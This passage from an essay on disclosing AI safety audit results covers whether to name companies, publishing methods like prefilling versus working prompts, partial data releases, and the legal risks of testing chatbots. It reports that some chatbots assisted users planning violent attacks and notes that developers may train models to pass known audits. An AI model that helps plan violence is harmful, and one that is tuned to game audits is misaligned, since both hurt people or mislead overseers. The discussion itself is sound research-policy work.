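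When disclosure is private, outsiders must rely on what the auditor and the company tell them. A reader of GAO's report can't judge whether the prompts were realistic or whether OpenAI is right about who contributed what. An independent reviewer with access to the transcripts could settle much of that dispute without publishing them.

Whether to name the companies is a separate decision. An earlier audit of ten chatbots, from November and December 2025, named them. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses and Perplexity in 100%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. Such figures let buyers compare products and put pressure on the worst performers, but attackers can also use them to choose a chatbot. GAO had less to gain from naming the companies because its results could not support a comparison.

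Rager and colleagues argue for publishing audit methods. They acknowledge that transparency could lead developers to train their models to pass a known audit, but they consider public awareness more important, particularly as prefilling was already well known. Their argument is convincing for the crawler as a method, because another method could still catch a developer who trained a model to pass the crawl, and without publication nobody outside the team could have repeated the audit or found its errors.

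But their argument is mainly about developers who game the test, and less about people who misuse the results. Prefilling was already public, which is a reason to publish the technique. It is not a reason to publish every weakness the technique reveals, because a newly discovered gap in a model's safeguards is new information even if the method used to find it is old.

Researchers can also publish part of their data. Kireyev released his refusal labels, risk scores and prompt embeddings, but not the text of the conversations. The release includes keys for matching the data to the original conversations, which others have to get from the source dataset under its own conditions. López-Ávila and colleagues plan to release their datasets and the code that generated them. Their harmful prompts are requests for political manipulation, which are easy to write, so the release would give an attacker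 little help, while other developers could use the pairs to train and test a similar boundary.

There is a strong case for publishing everything about over-refusals, including the prompts. For gaps in a hosted model's safeguards, it makes more sense to publish the findings but give the working prompts only to the developer and an independent reviewer. This works less well for released weights because the developer can't repair the copies in circulation. Delaying publication therefore does little to help get them fixed, and a dangerous detail stays useful for as long as people keep the model.

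### Terms of use and the law

Researchers may break a company's rules by testing its safeguards. FedScoop reports that Google's policy bans using its models to produce material that encourages or helps with dangerous acts. Read literally, this covers a test like GAO's, which finds a gap only when the chatbot produces such material. A test of over-refusal seldom breaks such rules because its requests are harmless, though a filter may still misclassify them as harmful and flag the account.

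Losing an account would do a government office little harm, but a university researcher whose project depends on one may avoid the most sensitive questions, or test only models whose developers have agreed to the testing. Such agreements can bring better access, but they also give the developer some influence over what the researcher tests and publishes.

American law gives researchers only partial protection. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, meaning work to find or correct security flaws. It is unclear whether a chatbot's harmful answer counts as a security flaw, and its refusal to answer a harmless question almost certainly does not. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing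 their account.

US copyright law bans people from bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined researchers' request for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office had reasoned that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The next regular review of exemptions is due in 2027.

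The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and it allows the European Commission to evaluate the models itself. It gives independent researchers no general right to test them. Researchers have the most freedom with models whose weights are public, which they can run on their own computers without risking an account ban, although the licence may still restrict what they do with the model.
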